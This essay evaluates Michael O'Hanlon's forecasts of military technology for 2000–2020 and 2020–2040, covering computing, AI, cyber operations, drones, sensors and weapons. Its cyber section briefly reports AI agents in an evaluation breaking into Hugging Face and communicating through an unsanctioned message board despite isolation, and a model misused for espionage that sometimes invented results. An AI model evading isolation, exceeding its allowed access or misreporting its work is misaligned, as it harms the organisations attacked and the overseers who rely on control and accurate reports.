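# Michael O'Hanlon's forecast of military technology, 2020–2040

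## How O'Hanlon grades technologies, and how his first forecast scored

Michael O'Hanlon is an American defense analyst who directs foreign policy research at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to his Brookings biography, he studied physics and engineering at Princeton, earned a doctorate there in public and international affairs, and worked at the Congressional Budget Office from 1989 to 1994. In September 2018 he published *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, in which he estimates how far about 40 kinds of technology, from sonar to artificial intelligence, will advance in two decades. His first such forecast, the book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), looked ahead to 2020. He graded that book himself in a 2018 companion paper, *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*.

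### The 1990s debate

O'Hanlon wrote the book in response to a debate about a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA). An RMA is a change in technology, organization and tactics large enough to make older ways of fighting obsolete. The usual examples come from the 1930s and 1940s, when blitzkrieg, carrier aviation and then nuclear weapons overturned existing war plans. In the 1990s, many American analysts thought another one was near.

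The idea had Soviet roots. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in his foreword to Andrew Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that Soviet military writers of the 1970s saw a period of major change coming and thought American weapons programs were bringing it about. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Marshall asked Krepinevich, a new member of his staff, to find out whether they were right, and Krepinevich's 1992 assessment concluded that they were.

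Krepinevich (1994) put the case to a wider public in *Cavalry to Computer*. He defined a military revolution as what happens when new technologies in many military systems combine with new operational concepts and new organizations to raise the effectiveness of armed forces dramatically, often tenfold or more. He counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. He argued that technology was necessary for a revolution but never sufficient. Cannon, for example, had been on European battlefields in significant numbers for almost a century before artillery transformed siege warfare.

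Krepinevich saw the Gulf War as a precursor to the revolution, like the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks and aircraft broke the German lines within hours but British commanders had no plan to exploit the breakthrough. In the same essay for The National Interest, he pointed out that American aircraft dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in 1991 as they had on Southeast Asia in 1972, roughly nine thousand. He expected armed forces to learn to find and strike far more targets, over a far greater area and in far less time. He also warned that rivals might catch up with the United States, because information technology was getting cheap and much of it was civilian.

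Proponents wanted the Pentagon to act on this by moving money from readiness and overseas operations into research, experiments and new weapons. In *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, a Brookings essay from the late 1990s, O'Hanlon called their concerns sensible. He wrote that dominant powers do grow complacent and that peacetime is often the best time for armed forces to innovate. But he put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change.

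Much of his doubt concerned sensors. Weather, dust and smoke had degraded infrared and laser systems in the Gulf War, even though the Iraqis used no countermeasures against advanced munitions. In Mogadishu in 1992–94, American forces found and destroyed only about 2 of the 60 mortars that fired. Faster computers would not help if the data going into them were poor. Engines, rocket propellants and armor were improving only gradually, and O'Hanlon was not convinced that military technology as a whole was advancing faster than it had in the 1960s and 1970s.

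He set out a position based on these doubts in the introduction to the 2000 book, which Brookings posted in 2016. He agreed with the proponents that computers and electronics would bring major advances. But he rejected as wrong or badly overstated their claims that sensors would make the battlefield "transparent" and that vehicles, ships and aircraft would become drastically lighter, faster and stealthier. He was skeptical but less sure about space weapons, energy beams and advanced biological agents. He advised continuing research and experiments but putting off the wholesale replacement of major weapons.

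The argument continued after the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In his 2003 article *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, Krepinevich reported that guided weapons made up 7 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 and about 70 percent in 2003. But he judged the revolution incomplete because the Taliban and the Iraqi army had both fought in ways that a Cold War soldier would have recognized.

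### From physics to a rating

RMA proponents often started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and argued that rocketry, armored vehicles and bioengineering were starting to advance at a similar pace. O'Hanlon built his method to test that inference. He divides military technology into categories and assesses how fast each is advancing, so that a few exciting examples don't determine the whole forecast.

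O'Hanlon begins with physics, to find the limits of the possible. Some analysts in the 1990s expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent. Electromagnetic radiation penetrates at most 100 to 200 meters of water, and sonar was already a mature technology, so he could set that idea aside without studying any particular research program. He then reads the scientific, engineering and defense literature to learn what laboratories are working on. There he encountered the proposal to replace the heavy Abrams tank with thinly armored vehicles that would move at up to 200 kilometers an hour and survive by sensing the enemy first. He found no trend in engines or armor that could produce such a vehicle. Finally, he asks experts, including scientists at several of the national weapons laboratories, to criticize his provisional estimates.

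An outsider cannot easily check that last step. Captain James FitzSimonds (2001), reviewing the book for the Naval War College, found its thesis valid and its projections reasonable, but objected that O'Hanlon relied heavily on newspapers and trade periodicals and neither named his experts nor indicated whether they agreed with him. In the retrospective, O'Hanlon thanks the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and several think tanks, but again doesn't name the experts or say whether they agreed with him.

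O'Hanlon forecasts 20 years ahead because he considers that long enough to count as real extrapolation and short enough for current laboratory research to be a guide, since many defense systems take about that long to develop. The F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class aircraft carrier were all in research or prototype form by 2000, so he concedes that "predictions" is almost too grand a word for what he wrote about such large platforms.

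Each technology gets one of three ratings:

- Moderate: performance (speed, range, lethality or whatever matters most) improves by a few percent, or at most by a couple of tens of percent, over the 20 years.
- High: forces can do battlefield tasks far better than before, by perhaps 50 to 100 percent where anyone can put a number on it.
- Revolutionary: forces can accomplish important battlefield tasks that they could not even attempt before.

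O'Hanlon rightly calls these terms "subjective and somewhat imprecise". An improvement of a third, for example, falls between moderate and high. The top rating has no percentage because it concerns what new things a force can do, which depends on tactics and enemies as much as on the device.

### The scorecard for 2000–2020

In the book O'Hanlon rated 29 technologies. The table sorts them by that rating and by what he made of it in the retrospective.

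| Rating in 2000 | Stood in 2018 | Changed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary (2) | Computer hardware; computer software | None |
| High (8) | None | Down to moderate: chemical sensors; biological sensors; radio communications; laser communications; radio-frequency weapons; nonlethal weapons; biological weapons. Up to revolutionary: robotics |
| Moderate (19) | Optical, infrared and ultraviolet sensors; sound, sonar and motion sensors; magnetic detection; particle beams as sensors; explosives; fuels; jet engines; internal-combustion engines; rockets; ships; armor; stealth; weapons of mass destruction other than biological; particle beams as weapons; electric guns; lasers; long-range kinetic-energy weapons | Up to high: radar and radio sensors; missiles |

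Nineteen ratings stayed the same and 10 changed. The unchanged ones were both "revolutionary" ratings and 17 of the 19 "moderate" ones. All eight "high" ratings changed. O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus and acknowledged that the grade might provoke hecklers.

Someone who rated all 29 technologies moderate in 2000, without studying any of them, would have gotten 24 right by O'Hanlon's revised grades, compared with his own 19. That forecast would also have had a smaller total error. O'Hanlon missed ten technologies by one grade each, for a total of ten grades. The all-moderate forecast would have missed by two grades each on hardware, software and robotics and by one grade each on radar and missiles, for a total of eight.

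When most technologies change slowly, a count of correct forecasts mainly rewards people for expecting slow change. But a forecast of moderate progress for every technology would have been useless to a planner, because it would have missed all five that moved faster. O'Hanlon predicted faster progress for ten technologies. He was wrong about seven of them, but the three he got right were among those five.

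The 17 correct "moderate" ratings still deserve some credit, even if they look easy now, because influential people in the 1990s were predicting the opposite and asking for money on that basis. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that the Army should have foreseen in the 1990s that the technology for its Future Combat System, an ambitious program that failed, was decades away. A well-argued "moderate" rating for engines and armor was a warning of that kind.

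O'Hanlon assigned the grades himself and did not apply his percentages strictly. By his account, the best infrared detector arrays became up to 100 times more sensitive in 20 years, measured by pixels per array. The number of transistors on a chip also grew about a hundredfold, from roughly 10 million in 2000 to more than a billion in 2015. Yet he rated computer hardware revolutionary and left infrared sensors at moderate, because infrared light still cannot pass through water, soil or metal, however good the detector, whereas cheap processors made possible armed drones and mortar rounds that steer themselves. That is a defensible view of what matters in battle, but it is a different test from the percentages. The "moderate" rating also doesn't match his description of the infrared gains as either revolutionary or a rapid evolution.

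Jet engines raise the same difficulty. A modern fighter engine has about twice the thrust of one from a generation earlier, which would earn a "high" on his scale, but he kept the rating at "moderate" because top speeds had hardly changed. He raised radar to "high" but cites little beyond better algorithms that help satellites pick out moving vehicles. Someone else grading the same evidence could have changed several ratings in the table. O'Hanlon also graded his forecast two years before the period it covered had ended.

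O'Hanlon names two main errors, robotics and the vulnerability of computers to attack, and suggests that the second may be the most consequential development of the whole period. The tally doesn't reflect this omission, the largest in the forecast, because cyber vulnerability was never among the 29 technologies.

In both errors, he judged the underlying computing correctly but misjudged what organizations would do with it. By his account, drones improved because computers and other enabling technologies became small enough to fit into many kinds of machine, where they reinforced one another, whereas he had looked at technologies one at a time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American forces also had urgent reasons to hunt for individuals from the air without risking pilots, and they adapted quickly. By 2018 the Defense Department owned some 20,000 unmanned vehicles. The armed forces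 handled computers badly, putting software into nearly every weapon and supply system and for years giving little thought to how an enemy might break in.

O'Hanlon anticipated this objection in the introduction to his 2000 book, where he granted that critics who would call military revolutions the deliberate creations of armed forces were "largely right". He still focused on technology, arguing that a major new weapon had contributed to each of the ten revolutions on Krepinevich's list. For the forecast to 2040 he added ten categories, including offensive cyber operations. These fill the gap in his own list but do less to address combinations, since he still rates the technologies one by one.

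### What independent graders found

Outside judges have also scored part of the 2000 forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 by five writers from the 1990s. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of them, more than any other source. Ten senior civilian scientists of the US Army scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as real if a developed country had built a system and qualified it in tests, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

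That figure is not O'Hanlon's own score. Kott and Perconti declined to compare the forecasters, partly because they had turned hedged predictions into definite statements and so ignored his long discussions of uncertainty. The figure doesn't contradict his 19 out of 29 either, because they asked whether something would exist, while he had estimated how much it would improve. Some of the statements were fairly safe, such as the prediction that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, which accounted for three of O'Hanlon's seven overestimates. That omission helps explain why statements about sensing averaged 0.95 in their study, although O'Hanlon thought he had been too optimistic about sensors.

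The comparison between fields does support O'Hanlon. Forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Nearly all of the 81 statements predict that something will exist, so a low average mostly means that promised hardware failed to appear, as O'Hanlon had told its proponents to expect. The few statements predicting that something would not happen, such as tanks getting lighter, all came from him.

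Forecasts score much lower under stricter tests. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Each forecast had to name a year, and it succeeded only if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast's time span before or after that year.

Kott and Perconti consider the most serious limitation of their work to be that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) looked for such misses in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*. STAR21 was a large 1992 study in which the National Research Council forecast technology for the Army, in most fields about 15 years ahead. Senior Army scientists reviewed its 104 topics and sorted the results into five groups. Very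 few forecasts had been too cautious, and the remaining results split about evenly between right, too optimistic, wrong and missed altogether. The overall grade was about a C. The misses included the World Wide Web and the problem of information security.

The STAR21 panel and O'Hanlon thus overlooked much the same danger, though Kott and Perconti's list suggests it was foreseeable. The list includes a prediction that computer viruses would reach and destroy an enemy's machines over a network, drawn from a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer, and a 1996 report by the defense analyst Michael Vickers. The eight statements about cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94. Only one of the eight came from O'Hanlon, and it concerned radio-frequency weapons.

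## The forecast for computing, AI, cyber operations and robots

O'Hanlon sorts the technologies in his 2018 forecast into four groups. The 29 old categories and ten new ones should make 39, but his table has only 38 rows. It omits long-range kinetic-energy weapons, the last entry in the old table. He doesn't explain the omission, and his text still briefly mentions such weapons.

| Group | Kept from 2000 | New in 2018 | Rows |
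|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 7 | None | 7 |
| Computers and communications | 4 | Offensive cyber operations; system of systems/internet of things; AI and big data; quantum computing | 8 |
| Projectiles, propulsion and platforms | 10 | Battery-powered engines; satellites | 12 |
| Other weapons and key technologies | 7 | Chemical weapons; nanomaterials; 3D printing; human enhancement | 11 |

Robotics is in the platforms group, but O'Hanlon discusses it with computers because he attributes its progress largely to theirs. He expects both fields to keep advancing quickly until 2040, and he also expects breakthroughs in AI and big data. In Defense News' *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021), he wrote that digital technology would probably lead any military revolution in that period. He was wary of predicting one on the scale of World War II's, partly because nuclear weapons still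 deter great powers and because precision strike and robotics were already about 30 years old, counting cruise missiles.

### Computing and communications

Most of the digital forecast depends on faster computers. By O'Hanlon's figures, the number of transistors on a chip grew from several thousand around 1970 to more than a billion by about 2015. The hundredfold increase after 2000 means the number doubled about every 2.3 years, already a little slower than the 18 to 24 months he gave for Moore's law. He granted that the law might not hold, but he still expected rapid progress because so much existing computing power remained unexploited.

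His example is software that automatically combines data from many satellites and other sensors. With it, a force could spread its surveillance over many small satellites, so it would lose less capability if an enemy shot down a few large ones. O'Hanlon (2022), in *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, added that chip designers would respond to a slowdown by putting more processor cores on each chip and building more specialized chips.

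He was right on both counts. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 8 billion transistors in 2015. Its 2024 Blackwell processor had 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, or 104 billion on each, so the number per piece again doubled roughly every 2.4 years. Blackwell is also specialized for the arithmetic that AI requires.

Quantum computing has its own row in the table, but O'Hanlon discusses it very little. He includes it in a figure for Pentagon spending and doubts that it could pick out a submarine's wake from the movements of the ocean surface. It is too early to judge this part of the forecast.

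O'Hanlon is more pessimistic about communications. American forces got used to moving huge amounts of data around the battlefield because al-Qaida and the Taliban could not interfere, and he expects a stronger enemy to end that. Radio is a fairly mature technology, though better computers help radios hop between frequencies, and lasers could carry messages through space, where there are no clouds to block them. But he thinks the threats will grow much more serious, including jamming, attacks on undersea cables and satellites, and hacking of the radios' own software. A high-altitude nuclear explosion would also produce an electromagnetic pulse, which does more damage as electronics get smaller. In 2017 the Army was studying how a brigade might fight for an extended period without contact with higher headquarters.

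The war in Ukraine has borne out much of this. Both armies jam radio and satellite navigation heavily along the front. Ukrainian units have relied on Starlink, a commercial network of thousands of small satellites, to stay connected. O'Hanlon had recommended this kind of dispersed system as protection against attacks in space.

### Artificial intelligence

O'Hanlon defines AI systems as computers that learn by trial and error, using some mechanism that signals whether they are right, and then apply what they have learned to new data. His example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing images. To train a system of this kind, people first label a large set of pictures. The software guesses what each picture contains, compares its guess with the label and adjusts itself to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can pick out missiles or people in unlabeled pictures.

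O'Hanlon rated the odds of major breakthroughs by 2040 as high but offered little evidence. His footnote to that sentence cites an MIT Technology Review article, "Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?" He also reports that annual Pentagon spending on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work rose from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.4 billion in 2017, an increase of about a third, or less than 6 percent a year. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, considered these technologies central to the "third offset", the Pentagon's plan to preserve its military edge through new technology.

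The breakthroughs in AI came early in the period and went well beyond what O'Hanlon described. His examples of AI mostly involve recognizing things or combining data from sensors. As of late 2026, general-purpose models write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. His definition of AI still fits these models because they learn by correcting errors, but he did not suggest that one system might do so many kinds of work.

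The Pentagon has bought AI on a similar scale. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to about $1.3 billion. Two months later it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

O'Hanlon wrote that progress would depend partly on whether the Pentagon could build good relations with Silicon Valley. It did not do so with Anthropic, which sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

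O'Hanlon also thought it "far from clear" that the United States would lead in AI, because he saw warnings that China, Russia or both might soon take the lead, and he repeated this in 2022. So far he has been too pessimistic, since the strongest publicly available models in December 2026 are American. But he was right to take China seriously as a competitor. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best closed models. Russia has produced nothing close to the leading models.

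O'Hanlon inferred that whoever led in AI would also lead in military robots. The war in Ukraine counts against that. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is a leader in AI, yet their armies have more experience with combat drones than any others, gained largely with cheap drones built from civilian parts. Manufacturing capacity and the pressure of war have mattered more than the best AI models.

### Robots and swarms

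In the near term, O'Hanlon expected self-driving battlefield supply vehicles, stealthier long-range drones, and robotic boats and submarines. The Army was already testing an armed version of one vehicle, Wingman, with soldiers deciding whether to fire. He thought the larger change would come from swarms, in which many small robots share information and coordinate their movements. A swarm could find the weakest point in a defense and concentrate there. It could also attack parked aircraft, since a small charge in the right place can disable a wing or an engine. Countries reluctant to attack with swarms might still use them as shields against artillery or to jam radars ahead of their own aircraft.

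O'Hanlon based this on prices. In 2018 a drone that could fly for 10 hours and 100 kilometers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a quadcopter with a range of about a kilometer cost only hundreds. A hundred quadcopters would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and he argues that some of them would probably get through almost any defense. If a defense has a 95 percent chance of destroying each drone, independently of the others, then five out of 100 get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is about 0.6 percent. He makes an exception for a defense that clears a whole area at once. A strong jammer can come close to that, because it may disable many drones together.

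Fighting in Ukraine has confirmed the argument about numbers. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. Ukraine could accept such losses because the drones cost only a few hundred dollars each. In March 2025 its defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year, three times as many as in 2024. Many fly 10 kilometers or more, so O'Hanlon underestimated the range a few hundred dollars would buy.

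His prediction about parked aircraft came true on June 1, 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks near several Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged bombers. But President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, so Ukraine used many people to do what O'Hanlon had expected a swarm to do. Coordinated swarms have developed more slowly. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described Ukrainian units using them in combat, usually with only about three drones at a time.

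O'Hanlon was also too cautious about robots at sea. He listed gathering intelligence, clearing mines and defending against small attack craft as likely jobs for robotic boats, but not sinking warships, which Ukraine did with explosive-laden drone boats in early 2024. He also cited a $100,000 underwater glider that had crossed the Atlantic and designs that might cost a tenth as much. It is too early to judge his forecast for underwater robots, since they have seen little combat.

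American forces have adopted unmanned systems more slowly than the technology allows, and their pace has again been harder to predict than the technology itself. O'Hanlon cited a proposal for a Navy with 40 unmanned surface vessels and 40 unmanned underwater vessels as a sign that planning had become concrete. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems of several kinds within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds.

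### Who decides to fire

O'Hanlon expects armed forces to let robots decide when to use force in some cases, despite the ethical and legal risks, because combat will often move too fast for a person to approve each shot. A side that waits for approval may lose to one that does not, so each has a reason to stop requiring human approval even if both would prefer to keep it.

In Ukraine, jamming has been at least as strong a reason as speed to make drones more autonomous. A drone that needs its pilot becomes useless when it loses the radio link, which often happens in the last few hundred meters. Engineers added software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that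 hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

In his 2018 Brookings essay *The role of AI in future warfare*, O'Hanlon imagined robotic sea mines that occasionally move to fill gaps in a minefield, even when an enemy has cut their communications with one another. This example comes close to giving jamming as a reason for autonomy, which he did not do in his forecast from the same year.

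For full autonomy, O'Hanlon relied on an estimate by General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Selva said in 2016 that in about a decade, or around 2026, the United States could be able to build a robot that decides when to shoot and whom to kill, though it had no plans to do so. When O'Hanlon revisited the estimate in 2022, he wrote that such a robot was "likely still close to a decade away", which moved the date to about 2031.

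Whether O'Hanlon's revision was too cautious depends on what counts as deciding whom to kill. A drone that searches an area and attacks anything its software classifies as a soldier requires little beyond existing technology. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, although it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own. By this narrow standard, Selva's estimate was about right and O'Hanlon's revised date was too late. A robot that can reliably distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or recognize that someone is surrendering, is much harder to build and may not arrive even by the revised date.

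### Cyber operations

In the 2018 forecast, O'Hanlon says modern armed forces made themselves vulnerable to cyberattack, a problem he had overlooked in 2000, by connecting important systems to the internet, running them on flawed software and often protecting them with little more than a password. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found almost no major American weapon system whose computers it could confidently vouch for. O'Hanlon thinks the United States probably has the best offensive cyber forces in the world but may also be among the most vulnerable countries, because it has computerized so much, often carelessly.

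O'Hanlon doubts that the threat of retaliation will prevent an attack. An aggressor could paralyze American networks just long enough to seize its objective, without needing to do lasting damage, and then accept retaliation. In an interview with Welch and Schneider (2023), in *War in Taiwan*, he compared this to Japan's plan in 1941 to cripple the Pacific fleet and consolidate its gains before the United States could recover. He named command-and-control systems as the best target for an enemy and attributed their vulnerability partly to the military's dependence on commercial software with many bugs.

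O'Hanlon cited two civilian cases as evidence. One was the breach at the software company SolarWinds, where someone had set an important password to "solarwinds123", though investigators never showed that the hackers had used it. The other was the 2021 ransomware attack that interrupted fuel deliveries through the Colonial Pipeline. This case supports his argument better, because the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that lacked two-factor authentication.

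O'Hanlon's main scenario, a cyberattack at the start of a war, has so far had only one serious test in combat. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. The timing matched his forecast, but the attack did not bring Russia the quick success he feared. If he expected cyberattacks to decide the opening of every war, his forecast was too strong. However, his claim mainly concerned the United States, and nobody has yet tried such an attack on American forces in a major war.

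In the Brookings essay, O'Hanlon expected many of NATO's military systems to be harder to hack by 2040, because the alliance would have had two decades to fix problems that everyone already understood. He doubted that the civilian infrastructure those systems depend on would improve as much. He also predicted automated intrusion, in which software with massive computing power keeps changing its tactics in response to the defenses it meets.

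By 2025, hackers had begun to use AI to run cyber operations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) described an operation against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers misused Anthropic's own model, which the company estimated did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results.

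O'Hanlon imagined a government directing cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. His forecast doesn't include software escaping its operators' control in this way.

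He was also too cautious about timing, since he offered automated intrusion as a possibility for 2040. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. The center found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). It judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, which supports O'Hanlon's view that much of the danger comes from carelessness.

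## The forecast for sensors, vehicles and weapons

Outside computing and robotics, O'Hanlon expected most military technology to improve slowly through 2040. Most vehicles, ships, aircraft and sensors are mature, and physics limits how much better they can get. But he thought progress might be very fast in a few fields, including lasers, hypersonic missiles and reusable rockets.

### Two limits set by physics

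Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant ship however sensitive the receiver is. O'Hanlon works out the limit with the Pythagorean theorem. The Earth's diameter is about 8,000 miles, so its radius is about 4,000. Take a triangle whose corners are the Earth's center, a radar at altitude h, and the farthest point on the surface that the radar can see, at distance d. The beam just grazes the surface there, so it meets the Earth's radius at a right angle:

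d² = (4,000 + h)² − 4,000² = 8,000h + h²

For an aircraft, h² is tiny compared with 8,000h, so d ≈ √(8,000h), or about 90 × √h, with both distances in miles. An aircraft at an altitude of 9 miles has a line of sight of about 90 × 3 = 270 miles, and one at 4 miles has about 180. A satellite at 400 miles has about 1,800. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, which can extend the range by up to 30 percent at some wavelengths, but it also weakens them.

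Because a radar's range to the horizon grows with the square root of its height, a radar must be four times as high to reach twice as far. A radar 100 feet up a ship's mast reaches only about 12 miles across the water, which is one reason missiles that skim the waves are dangerous. Armed forces can get around the limit by using more radars. O'Hanlon expected networks of small radars on drones to do work that had required one large radar aircraft, with computers combining the data.

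Ships face a different limit because drag grows faster than speed. If drag rises with the square of speed, the power needed rises with the cube, so doubling a ship's speed takes eight times the power. O'Hanlon's example is a proposed three-hulled transport that would travel at 55 knots. It would need perhaps four to eight times as much power as today's large transports and carry only a quarter of the payload, or 16 to 32 times the power per ton carried. Even if it finished each voyage in half the time, it would burn roughly 8 to 16 times as much fuel per ton.

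Large warships therefore still travel at about 30 knots, as they did a century ago. O'Hanlon told Welch and Schneider that most aircraft speeds have also changed little, because aircraft fly most efficiently at around 500 miles per hour and nobody has found a design that changes this. These are good reasons to expect little change in speed, but they don't limit what a ship or aircraft can carry. The Ford-class carrier, for example, is about as fast as its predecessors but launches aircraft with electromagnets instead of steam.

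### Submarines, stealth, engines and armor

O'Hanlon thinks people misjudge wars when they forget the limits of sensors. In Defense News, he recalled that many expected NATO's aircraft to easily intimidate Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999. The aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defenses, and from there they could not reliably find small units through the spring clouds.

Navies still depend on sound to find submarines, because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. In the retrospective, O'Hanlon judged that submarines were probably getting quieter faster than sonar was getting more sensitive. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, often had a range of less than 10 kilometers. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it.

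Low-frequency sonar with long arrays of receivers might raise that range about tenfold, and its advocates hope to find targets 100 kilometers away. But the published results O'Hanlon found were for fish, which lack the sound-absorbing coatings used on submarines. He expected submarines to keep their advantage in many waters. A tenfold gain against submarines would be the biggest surprise in his forecast for sensors.

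Detectors for weapons of mass destruction have to get close to their targets. Nuclear material gives off little radiation, and lead can block it. Biological detectors need a physical sample, and a government prototype took up to 15 minutes to identify a fairly narrow range of pathogens. O'Hanlon expected faster DNA analysis to help, but rated likely progress as moderate or moderately fast.

O'Hanlon expected stealthy aircraft to keep their edge over radar, though he thought sensors were improving fast enough that they could challenge it. Low-frequency radars are better at detecting such aircraft but worse at locating them precisely. Stealth can also limit an aircraft's speed. The B-21 bomber should look no bigger than a golf ball on radar, but its shape rules out supersonic flight.

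Engines improve in small steps. Car engines gained about a third in power for their size between 2000 and 2018, and tank engines improved at a similar rate. O'Hanlon cites a 2014 projection that about a dozen elements of an engine's operation would each improve by 2 to 5 percent. If 12 such gains compounded fully, the total would be 27 to 80 percent, and the top of that range would count as "high" on his scale. According to O'Hanlon's retrospective, most engines turn 20 to 30 percent of their heat into motion, and even an engine at the theoretical maximum would only about double that share.

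The main kinds of modern tank armor, such as ceramics and depleted uranium, date from the late twentieth century. O'Hanlon expected new protection to come largely from systems that shoot down incoming rounds, such as Israel's Trophy. He thought better explosives might cancel out improvements in armor. In Ukraine, both armies have relied heavily on improvised metal cages to protect tanks from drones.

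### Hypersonic missiles

O'Hanlon's conclusion lists seven things that may advance "very fast": laser weapons, reusable rockets, hypersonic missiles, rail guns, unmanned submarines, biological pathogens and nanomaterials. He included pathogens because the science needed to make new ones already existed and compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons remained hard to verify.

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected less from two of these fields, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons. Their *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020) advised the Pentagon to invest in these weapons where the military value was clear, but to expect only incremental advances.

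Hypersonic weapons travel faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. Ballistic missiles have long done so, but the newer weapons can maneuver for much of their flight, which makes them harder to intercept. Some use a rocket to reach high speed and then a scramjet, an engine that takes in air, to sustain it. Others use a rocket to reach high altitude and then glide to the target.

O'Hanlon thought hypersonic weapons might put any target on Earth within an hour's reach by 2040. A missile flying at Mach 8 to 10, the speeds he reported from recent tests, covers roughly 6,000 to 7,000 miles in an hour, but the farthest point on Earth is about 12,500 miles away. A country would need much faster gliders or launch sites closer to its targets.

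He was right that China and Russia would be serious competitors. A Pentagon official said in early 2018 that China had carried out 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States. Russia declared its Avangard glider operational in 2019, and China displayed a shorter-range glide missile, the DF-17, the same year. In 2021 China tested a glider that flew around the world. The US Army planned to field its first hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle, in fiscal year 2023 but had not finished fielding it by the end of 2025.

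O'Hanlon also expected these weapons to become substantially more affordable, which so far has been too optimistic. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more than ballistic missiles with maneuverable warheads and the same range. Some fast missiles can also be intercepted. In May 2023, a Patriot battery in Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia calls hypersonic.

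His forecast of the weapons' arrival was about right, but they have not yet transformed war. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, also expects armed forces to have more of these weapons by 2040 and thinks they could revolutionize offense.

O'Hanlon was more doubtful about defenses against long-range ballistic missiles, because decoys work well in space. With no air to slow it, a light balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead, and an attacker can hide the warhead inside a similar balloon. Even better sensors may not be able to distinguish the empty balloon from the one holding the warhead.

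### Lasers and microwaves

O'Hanlon expected that solid-state lasers would soon be able to destroy drones, mortar rounds and other nearby threats. He considered ship defense one of their most promising uses. He warned that lasers are limited in range, power and the number of targets they can destroy per minute, and that they work poorly in bad weather.

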